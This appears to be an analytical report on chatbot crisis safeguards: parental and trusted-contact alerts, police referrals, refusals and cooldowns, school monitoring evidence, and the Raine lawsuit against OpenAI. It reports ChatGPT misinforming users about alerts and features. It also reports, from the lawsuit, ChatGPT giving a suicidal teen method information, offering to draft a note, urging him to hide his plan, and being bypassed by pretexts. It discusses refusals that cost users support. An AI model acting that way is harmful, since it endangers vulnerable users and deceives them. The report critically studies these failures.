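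A parent who links the accounts because a child seems to be in trouble that night will get no alerts for the first three hours, and may take this to mean the child is safe. OpenAI has since mentioned the delay on its help pages, but the app should also state it on the screen where parents link the accounts.

Teenagers may also get wrong information about alerts. On one linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact their parents. A teenager who relies on that answer has not knowingly accepted the risk of an alert, and will have good reason to distrust the chatbot if one goes out.

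Parents can receive alerts only if their teenager has linked an account. OpenAI tries to identify minors who sign up as adults, but this may not work reliably. The testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning middle school and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned the age in its replies but never switched to the teen version. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute asks OpenAI to disclose how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system misses a case. These figures would be more informative than outside tests. The institute takes funding from some of the companies it evaluates but says it has full editorial independence.

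### Trusted Contact

Adults have had a similar option, Trusted Contact, since May 2026. It lets a user name one adult whom OpenAI may alert. OpenAI describes the process as follows.

1. The user adds the contact in ChatGPT's settings. The feature becomes active only if the contact accepts the invitation within a week, and either person can end the arrangement later.
2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
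3. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to have that conversation.

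The design addresses several objections to contact alerts by letting the user choose the contact in advance, requiring the contact's agreement and having a person check every alert. The early notice lets the user reach the contact first, but it comes before the human check, so someone wrongly flagged by the detector may spend up to an hour worrying that a friend is about to hear from OpenAI. Some users may also stop writing when they see the notice.

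Although an hour is quick for a review team, it is slow in a crisis. If Nora, in the invented example, had used such a feature, a review that began when she disclosed her thoughts at 10:40 might have ended at 11:40, twenty minutes after she signed off. Trusted Contact therefore suits a danger that lasts days better than one that lasts minutes, and the chatbot still has to ask about immediate safety during the review.

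Trusted Contact protects only people who have set it up, and it is easy to miss. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, Chatterjee's editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague created a new account that September, the app offered a choice of voices but did not mention the feature. When the colleague asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it knew of no such feature and suggested that it might belong to another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

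An OpenAI spokesperson said that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. The spokesperson also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The sample was only a handful of users, but the new account shows that OpenAI did not offer the feature during sign-up.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others, so they may resist naming anyone. Offering the feature to every new user would avoid some of this reluctance, and OpenAI could do it by adding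 one screen.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from threats to the user's own life. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process for threats to others. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

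OpenAI relaxed its criteria for these referrals after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it did not consider the conversations evidence of a credible and imminent plan. Families of victims have since sued OpenAI. The current criteria allow for the possibility that a user is dangerous even without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but by April 2026 it wrote that it does notify them.

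People who plan violence may not describe the whole plan to a chatbot, so requiring all three details would miss some of them. But dropping the requirement will also send police to more people who were venting or writing fiction. The company doesn't report how many referrals it has made or what share turned out to be justified, so outsiders can't judge whether the balance is sensible.

In August 2025, OpenAI said its policy was not to involve the police in self-harm cases because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". This is defensible, given that involuntary dispatches harm some people. But it leaves reviewers with nobody to alert when an adult has no trusted contact, however serious the case.

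The policy may be different for minors. Gulfshore Business' *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* reported in 2025 that the teen version could involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI mentions only alerts to parents in such cases, so families can't be sure whether the police could be involved.

### Companion apps and Meta

Character.AI relied on time limits and age limits more than on alerts. By late 2024, it had announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the platform. It introduced parental controls in March 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Parents could receive a weekly summary of which characters their child talked to and for how long, but not what they talked about. The summary might reveal heavy use, but it would not help during a crisis.

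In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect in late November. The trigger is age, so the company doesn't have to judge any individual's state of mind, but the ban also takes the companion away from teenagers who were using it without trouble. Tapering is kinder than a sudden cut-off, and the Replika experience suggests that attached users need the time. To find out whether the ban helped, researchers would need to know whether teenagers went back to friends, moved to another app or lied about their age. Harrison Dupré reported in October 2026 that the company is now bankrupt (*We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*), so it is uncertain who will maintain these limits.

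Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) states that its chatbot for adults, Pi, acknowledges a user's distress, points to local crisis services through ThroughLine, and interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. Pi tells users that it is an AI in the first chat and whenever they ask. It may also pause some conversations so that the user takes a break.

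That pause is a cooldown during a possible crisis, the response with the weakest experimental support. It would be easier to defend if Pi used it only when its own replies had become dangerous and it could not correct them. The protocol doesn't specify the pause's trigger or length and reports no results. Google's Gemini had a similarly abrupt policy in February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. When its filter rated a prompt very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation.

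Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. It also said it was building similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI. Requiring several searches filters out some that are accidental or made out of idle curiosity, but the same rule would work badly for a chatbot, where a teenager may describe a plan in detail once and never repeat it. Meta also offers other companies a safety model, Llama Guard, that can detect content about suicide and self-harm. Developers choose whether to use it, so an app built on Meta's technology may lack this protection.

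### Error rates and outcomes

Makers of specialised health products have published more about their detectors' errors than the large chatbot companies have in the documents describing these features. Sword Health and Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, both reported how many cases their detectors missed. Their task was easier because they could ask clinicians to label conversations from, or modelled on, a single kind of service. But their papers show that a company can publish its detector's errors without revealing anyone's identity.

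OpenAI could almost immediately calculate the share of Trusted Contact cases that its reviewers confirm, because they check every case before an alert goes out. That share would estimate the detector's positive predictive value on real conversations. Missed cases are harder to count, because reviewers would have to read a random sample of conversations that the detector did not flag, and few of those would contain serious cases. Sampling mostly from conversations just below the detector's threshold would find more missed cases while requiring reviewers to read fewer private chats.

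Learning how these alerts affect people would require asking them. In an optional survey a day after an alert, OpenAI could ask the contact whether they reached the user and whether the alert helped. It could ask the user the same questions, and whether they would keep the feature turned on. Many people would not answer, and those who did might be the most grateful or the angriest. Even so, their replies would be the first direct evidence on whether these alerts strengthen or damage relationships.

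## What unwanted interventions cost

Chatbot companies do not seem to have published any follow-up of people who received an intervention they did not need or want. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from surveys and interviews with chatbot users, from schools that scan pupils' writing, and from research in psychiatric hospitals. It is strongest for the most severe outcome, involuntary hospitalisation, whose effects researchers have measured in borderline cases. For needless helpline banners, the evidence is mainly complaints.

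### How 202 adults ranked six responses

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. About half (51.5%) had suicidal thoughts during that year, including 37.1% who had thought about killing themselves. Most participants (71.3%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most had access to care.

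Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They ranked six replies from most to least appropriate:

- Give the usual crisis resources at once, and only then carry on talking.
- Acknowledge what the user wrote, then give the same resources.
- Immediately connect the user to a human.
- Ask a few questions about safety and context, then suggest tailored resources or next steps.
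- Ask what kind of help the user wants, and keep talking while offering options.
- Continue the conversation, giving resources only if the user asks or the danger becomes clear.

Of the six responses, acknowledgement followed by resources ranked first overall, ahead of showing resources straight away. Participants disagreed most about an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last, both above the roughly 17% expected from random ranking. If a company made this its standard response, about a quarter of these participants would get the option they liked least.

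Varadarajan and colleagues then compared people at different levels of risk. They treated the first three replies in the list as resources or handoffs and the last three as engagement, and gave each participant a score:

score = mean rank of the engagement replies − mean rank of the resource and handoff replies

The score can range from −3 to +3, and because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means resources and handoffs ranked better. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers.

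A score of +0.07 is almost neutral. On average, the people at highest risk no longer preferred resources and handoffs to a longer conversation, though they did not reject them either. Because the score combines helpline numbers with a connection to a human, it can't show which of the two lost support. Someone who has been suicidal for years may rank a helpline number low because they have seen it so often.

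### Why people at higher risk want escalation less

One explanation is that escalation drives away the people it is meant to help. Of the 202 participants, 21.3% said they used AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. Some had practical reasons, such as one participant who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to look after him during a hospital stay. Connecting that person to a counsellor would not solve this problem, and might end the only conversation in which they felt able to talk.

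Another explanation is that being suicidal makes people refuse help they need. The most common reason for using AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Researchers have linked suicidal thoughts to the belief that one is a burden, and people generally underestimate how willing others are to help them, so someone might turn down a friend who would gladly come over. In the Koko trial, many of the people who denied being in crisis later said they had used a crisis service, which suggests that a first refusal is not always final.

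The survey can't separate these explanations. It recorded preferences about an imagined person at a single point in time, and a preference doesn't show which response keeps someone safe. If escalation drives people away, we would expect users who learn that a company may alert someone to disclose less or leave. If the refusal is part of the crisis, we would expect many of them to object at first and be glad a few weeks later. Both could happen, in different people or even in the same person.

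Under either explanation, it would be sensible for the chatbot's first reply to acknowledge what the person wrote, offer resources and ask what makes human contact difficult. The explanations lead to different decisions only if the person still refuses. A company may then have grounds to override the refusal, but only if the help it imposes works.

The survey also gives a reason to help users contact someone themselves. An AI had suggested professional or crisis support to nearly nine in ten participants, but this was not detectably associated with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49), though this may be because people with supportive friends get this suggestion more often. Still,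 a chatbot that helps Nora write a text to her sister reveals less about her than a company that contacts her sister directly.

### What a user loses when the chat stops

A cooldown can take away something the user relies on to stay safe. Among the 107 participants who considered it very or extremely important that AI help them avoid acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it helped often or almost every time. AI was the only mental health support that 16.3% of the whole sample used, so locking the chat would leave them with none. Of that group, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

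These are users' own judgements, and other answers in the same survey suggest that the conversations may not have been entirely safe. Two thirds of the participants with active suicidal thoughts said an AI had at least once normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unrealistic belief, compared with 44.1% of those without active suicidal thoughts. For someone in the first group, a pause could interrupt both the support and the harm, which is another reason to correct the chatbot's replies before pausing the chat.

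### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They recruited the adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Most of the 53 were satisfied with the conversation they described, and 60% did something constructive afterwards. About a fifth used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, a fifth sought professional care, and slightly fewer talked to a friend or relative.

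None of them reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept referring them to one. One person grew frustrated that the chatbot mostly repeated that advice, and the person then went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that people often need preparation before they can act on a referral, such as working out whom to contact and what to say.

In the Koko trial, by contrast, about 40% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service after a plain referral. The difference may be partly because Koko contacted people whose posts suggested imminent harm, whereas only four of the 53 people here described active suicidal thoughts. Koko also asked directly about the services it had listed. And people who readily ring helplines may be less likely to answer a survey about using chatbots in a crisis. The absence of helpline calls among 53 people is therefore weak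 evidence that referrals never work, but it does show that a company can repeatedly give a helpline number to someone who was never going to call it.

### Shame, anger and switching to another chatbot

An unwanted intervention can feel like rejection. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with ten mental health professionals and six people who had used chatbots for support. The interviews covered conversations in which a chatbot refused to continue or redirected the user. One woman felt ashamed when the chatbot told her she had raised something inappropriate. A man became angry and sad, and felt he was losing a friend. When a third user chatted about how alcohol affected him as he aged, the chatbot told him to see a doctor, and he began to wonder what the company might do with his information.

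Users disagreed about how gentle a refusal should be. The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer blunt refusals, because softer ones used the chatbot's usual voice and she couldn't tell when the safety system had intervened. This fits the complaints about OpenAI's unlabelled model switching. She also preferred Replika's wording, in which the chatbot apologised and said it was still learning to discuss the subject, because that did not blame her. A company can reduce the harm of a false positive by stating plainly that its system has intervened and that the user has done nothing wrong.

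One user responded to refusals from ChatGPT by moving to Gemini. If many people do this, a company's figures will overstate the intervention's benefit, because risky conversations that continue elsewhere disappear from its records. Users who switch may also end up with a chatbot that behaves worse. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user, who was disabled, found advice to walk outside distressing, and avoided 988 because she feared a police welfare check. The usefulness of a referral can thus depend on whether the person lives near good care.

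These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. *Beyond the Single Turn* drew its scenarios mainly from online accounts, which tend to be negative. The 53 users and professionals in its survey rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term effects. But only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had experienced a refusal when seeking support, so many of the ratings were opinions about other people's experiences.

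Direct complaints about helpline messages provide even less evidence. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one anonymous user writes that the messages appear when they are talking about their own past rather than asking for help, and that the interruptions make them angrier and more distressed. They ask for softer replies, a way to report mistakes and a setting that turns the messages off. A button for reporting mistakes would take little effort to use and would give the company data on false positives. The setting is harder to defend, because someone who turns the messages off while feeling well may need them later.

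### What happens when people stop disclosing

An intervention can also affect people who never receive it. If users expect an alert or a police visit, some will stop mentioning suicide, and no detector can find them. Varadarajan and colleagues link their participants' fear of professionals to earlier research, which suggests that worries about involuntary hospitalisation and the police lead some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from therapists and some people to avoid care. Most hotline users in the Trans Lifeline survey said that location tracing would make them uncomfortable disclosing how suicidal they were.

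Therapists see the same reaction after an actual intervention. A professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* said that clients often feel betrayed when she has to escalate, and may decide to tell her nothing in future so that she won't call the police again. She can try to repair the relationship over later sessions. A chatbot company that has alerted someone about a user usually has no such relationship to repair, although it could at least explain to the user what it did and why.

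A simple calculation shows how much lost disclosure a company can afford. Suppose that everyone at risk would confide in the chatbot if it only listened and offered resources. Escalation makes each disclosure more useful but stops some people from disclosing, and those people get no benefit. Escalation then helps overall only if:

share who still disclose > benefit per disclosure without escalation ÷ benefit per disclosure with escalation

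If escalation makes each disclosure 25% more useful, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, so the policy does more harm than good once over 20% of the people at risk stop disclosing. The similarity to the 21.3% who already feared telling a professional is a coincidence. Some of those people would still confide in a chatbot, and others who had never worried might stop. Researchers could estimate the real loss by randomly assigning new users to receive more or less detail about possible alerts, then comparing how often each group discloses.

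A company can't avoid this problem by keeping quiet about its policy. Users would disclose more at first, but each unexpected alert would give the user involved, and anyone they told, a good reason to stop.

### What school monitoring has produced

Schools have used automatic alerts for longer than chatbot companies have, and public records laws have let journalists examine the results. The best-documented system is Gaggle's, which scans what pupils write on school accounts. Around 1,500 US school districts use it, according to New West Record. GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Systems sell similar services.

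*Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them, or nearly 80 a month, to be nonissues. Over 200 came from homework. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

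In a Lawrence photography case reposted by the AI Incident Database, security guards took a student out of class for questioning. She later worked out that the picture that prompted this was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. Gaggle's alerts cover nudity and violence as well as self-harm, so these counts don't give an error rate for a suicide detector. The remaining third of the Lawrence alerts includes anything officials thought worth attention, not only emergencies.

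False alarms affect a large share of pupils when software scans everyone. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The student was glad the school cared about safety but thought the response was a bit excessive.

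People who receive the alerts say some of them helped. Lawrence officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver values even the false alarms, because they give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has compared similar schools with and without the software. Gaggle claims in its marketing that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself. A student's survival after an alert also doesn't show that the student would have died without it.

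### When the alert reveals something else

An alert about suicide can reveal private information unrelated to the danger. According to Newsday, the Vancouver records show that the software potentially outed at least six students to school officials after they wrote about being gay or transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said that one family learned of a student's sexuality or gender identity because of a Gaggle self-harm alert. For a teenager with hostile parents, this could make home less safe when the teenager may already be suicidal.

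Stored evidence can also leak. Gaggle kept a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records, officials accidentally sent them links to screenshots that anyone could open without a password. Some of these screenshots contained students' accounts of suicide attempts.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids part of this problem because it shares no transcript and lets the user choose the contact, whereas a pupil in Durham could not choose which adults would find out. But relatives who receive even a short message learn that something is wrong and may press for details. This risk is greater with parental alerts than with alerts to a chosen friend, since a parent may be contributing to the user's distress.

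### The same alert, different consequences

A false alarm in Vancouver could lead to a friendly chat with a counsellor, but one in Tennessee led to a 13-year-old girl spending a night in a cell. Friends had been teasing her in an online chat, and she replied with an offensive joke that read as a threat of violence. Gaggle flagged it, and she was arrested before the morning was over. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

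A software company that knows who will receive its alerts and what the law requires them to do can't dismiss the resulting harm as misuse. The harm from a false positive depends as much on the recipient as on the detector, so a chatbot company's choice of whom to alert partly determines what happens after a mistake.

Alerts about self-harm have led to forced examinations as well. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. The alerts led to 72 cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone they consider dangerous to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts, but Lurye doesn't report how many of the 72 children needed the examination or how they fared.

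### Involuntary hospitalisation in borderline cases

The most serious likely result of an emergency dispatch is a stay in a psychiatric hospital against the person's will. According to *Beyond risk*, the suicide rate in the first three months after discharge is about 100 times the global average. AlphaGalileo's *High risk of suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* reports a Swedish study that also found a high suicide risk after compulsory treatment. Mad in America describes a study that followed 905 patients for a year after they left hospital in the 1990s. Two thirds had felt forced into hospital, and 19% of the patients attempted suicide after release.

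Hospitals admit people who are already in great danger, so none of this establishes that hospitals cause suicides. A fair comparison needs similar patients, some admitted and some released. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment to make that comparison.

The study covered Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there arrives at an emergency department for a possible involuntary admission, the next available physician generally decides whether to admit them. Admission rates vary widely, from 64% for a physician near the bottom of the range to 93% for one near the top. Which physician a patient gets is close to chance, so patients of physicians with high and low admission rates should be similar in everything except how many of them are admitted.

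The effect of hospitalisation then follows from a division:

effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcome rates ÷ difference in hospitalisation rates

Suppose one physician admits 90% of patients and another admits 70%, and the first physician's patients have a death rate 0.2 percentage points higher. The extra deaths must come from the additional 20% of patients admitted, so hospitalisation raised their risk of death by 0.2 ÷ 0.20, or one percentage point. This works only if the choice of physician affects patients solely through the decision to admit them, which is a reasonable assumption here because a different team treats them afterwards.

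The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Its results apply only to the about 43% of patients whom some physicians would admit and others would release. The table shows what happened to these patients within three months of evaluation.

| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | about 2.1% |
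| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | about 5.9% |

Hospitalising 1,000 borderline patients would lead to about ten more deaths and 26 more people charged with a violent crime. The researchers suspect hospitalisation disrupts people's lives. Patients' earnings fell by an average of $1,128 in the following quarter, or about 19% of what those with jobs had earned before. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the month after hospitalisation.

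The findings do not apply to patients whom every physician would admit. The county's admission rate was also high, with physicians hospitalising 78% of the people they evaluated. In a place that admits fewer people, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit. The deaths include accidental overdoses as well as suicides. Still, the comparison is much better than directly comparing admitted patients with released ones, which showed no clear effect in the same data.

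Other research suggests that timing matters. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, linked hospitalisation to fewer suicide attempts over the next year among patients who had made an attempt within the past day. It found no such reduction among patients who had only suicidal thoughts or who had made an attempt two to seven days earlier. The study did not randomly assign patients, so hidden differences between them could have affected the results. For teenagers, the 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* found no research showing that hospitalisation reduces later attempts.

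Most people whom a chatbot flags have written about suicidal thoughts but have not just attempted suicide. They are therefore more like the veterans who did not clearly benefit from hospitalization than those who did. If the Allegheny results carry over, a hospital stay does more harm than good in borderline cases, so hospitalization in those cases would not be justified even if the detector were perfectly accurate. An attempt in progress is different, because the person may need emergency medical treatment to survive.

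### How much harm comes from the police visit itself

A police welfare check may end with a short conversation at the door and no trip to hospital. Researchers do not seem to have measured how such a visit affects someone's later risk of suicide. Facebook has scanned posts for signs of suicide risk since 2017 and can ask emergency services to check on a user, but it does not seem to have published what happened to the users who were checked on.

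Companies sometimes alert the authorities directly. Lurye describes a teenage girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software flagged the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and within hours she was arrested at school. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a private post can lead to an arrest before a teacher or parent has judged what it meant.

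Emanuel and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of being taken in for evaluation. In Allegheny County, relatives and others who want someone evaluated call a public hotline, where an official decides whether the case qualifies. If it does, police usually take the person to hospital. Callers are assigned to officials effectively at random, and some officials approve 73% of calls while others approve 95%, so the researchers could use the same method again.

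They found no significant effect on violent charges or on deaths by suicide or overdose. But the estimates were extremely imprecise and leaned towards harm, so the ride to hospital could be either harmless or dangerous. The estimates also include the effects of the hospital stays that often followed. A company that sends police to a user does not know whether the visit itself is safe, but it knows the visit may lead to a hospital stay that could make a borderline case worse.

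### Costs by response

The table lists the main problem each response causes when the user did not need or want it. "Measured" means researchers have estimated how often the problem occurs or how serious it is. "Reported" means individual people have described it, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from a different setting.

| Response | Main cost | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Irritation, or feeling dismissed | Reported by chatbot users in Ajmani and colleagues and *Beyond the Single Turn* |
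| Blocked reply or cooldown | Shame, lost support, or a move to another chatbot | Reported for refusals; inferred for cooldowns |
| Human review | Lost trust, and private disclosures that may leak | Inferred from school monitoring and from fear of telling professionals |
| Contact alert | Exposure to family, including secrets unrelated to the danger | Reported in schools by Newsday; inferred for chatbots |
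| Emergency dispatch | Police contact, and less disclosure afterwards | Reported for schools and therapy; effect on later deaths too imprecise to judge in Emanuel and colleagues |
| Hospitalisation after a dispatch | More deaths and violent charges, lower earnings, more use of shelters | Measured for borderline patients in one county by Emanuel and colleagues; inferred for chatbot users |

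## What the lawsuits over self-harm show

Many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies concern people in danger whom the safeguards did not protect. Like a medical case report, the complaint that opens each lawsuit describes one person in detail. It often quotes the conversation and can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose what goes into a complaint, and its claims remain allegations until a court has examined the evidence. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or self-harm.

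### The Raine family's complaint and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their case is especially useful because the complaint includes a detector's scores.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but never did. The parents learned what their son had told ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death.

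OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people in his life had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also blames his "failure to heed warnings" (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*) and lists misuse of ChatGPT among the possible causes (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

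OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The complaint quotes ChatGPT giving a suicidal teenager practical information about methods and offering to draft his suicide note. More context could change how typical these replies seem, but if the quotations are accurate, it is hard to imagine a context that would make the replies acceptable.

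### If both sides' numbers are right

The two sides' figures could both be correct, since a detector could have flagged 377 messages while ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times. In that case, OpenAI would have detected the danger without involving a person, and ChatGPT would have made many referrals that did not keep Adam safe.

To fix the first problem, the system needed a step that turned repeated flags into a human review or an alert. A different threshold would not have fixed it. With 23 messages above 90%, even a strict detector would have triggered repeatedly, and so would a rule requiring two or three signals.

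That conclusion depends on when the scores were produced. The complaint presents them as OpenAI's own records, but it also cites the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score text and images. If someone ran Adam's messages through the API after his death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it knew at the time.

A pattern is also easy to see once the outcome is known, and many living users may have as many flags as Adam did. Court papers in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) imply that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in March 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had a record like Adam's, OpenAI would have had 5,000 histories to read. At half an hour each, 63 full-time reviewers could have finished in a week. If one in 1,000 had such a record, finishing in a week would have taken 6,250 reviewers. OpenAI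 could find the true rate in its own data, and the families' lawyers could ask for it during discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

Some of the complaint's other numbers are less informative than they seem. It cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the Moderation API detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But such messages are so rare, by OpenAI's estimate, that a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. By the complaint's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A message recommending a suicide helpline usually contains the word "suicide", so this count may mix encouragement with attempts to help.

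The 0% score that the complaint reports for the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, is more worrying. If this is right, the detector flagged hundreds of earlier messages and then missed the most dangerous one. In the reply quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT acknowledged what he was asking about. A detector that read this reply together with the image and the earlier conversation would have been much more likely to flag the danger.

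### Why a hundred referrals may not have helped

According to a New York Times report reposted by the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT repeatedly showed Adam helpline messages, particularly when he asked about methods. He learned from ChatGPT that he could get past the safeguards by giving a harmless-sounding reason for his questions. Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reports that OpenAI and the family agree that he got round the safeguards but disagree about who is responsible. OpenAI argues that he broke its rules, while the family blames a product that a distressed teenager could easily defeat.

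The family has the better argument on this point. A suicidal person looking for information about methods has an obvious motive to get round a safeguard, so a company should expect them to try. Adam had also disclosed his suicidal thoughts many times, which was good reason to doubt an innocent explanation.

OpenAI's defence suggests another reason the referrals may have failed. If Adam had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help, then he had already tried what it advised, which was to contact a trusted person. ChatGPT could have asked whom he had told and what he had said, or helped him write a message that clearly asked for help. In the simulated refusals, chatbots almost never asked such questions.

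The complaint also alleges that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. In effect, he was describing a contact alert, and the chatbot advised against it. A single reply like that could undo the effect of many referrals. The timing of the referrals also matters, and the total of more than 100 doesn't show whether they were spread over the final weeks or mostly came before the harmful replies began.

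Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they also make him the kind of user the safeguards are meant to protect. They don't settle the question of cause. A jury wouldn't necessarily have to conclude that ChatGPT was the only cause to find OpenAI liable.

### What the family wants OpenAI to change

Besides damages, the family asks the court to order changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to:

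- verify users' ages, and require parental consent and offer parental controls for minors
- end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up
- tell parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- refuse questions about methods in a way that users can't circumvent
- warn users about psychological dependency
- stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures
- let an independent monitor audit its compliance every three months.

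Refusing to answer questions about self-harm methods is the easiest intervention to defend. A user who is wrongly refused loses very little, and the chatbot can still talk about how the person feels. No company can make the refusal impossible to get around, but a system that remembers what the user disclosed earlier could make it much harder.

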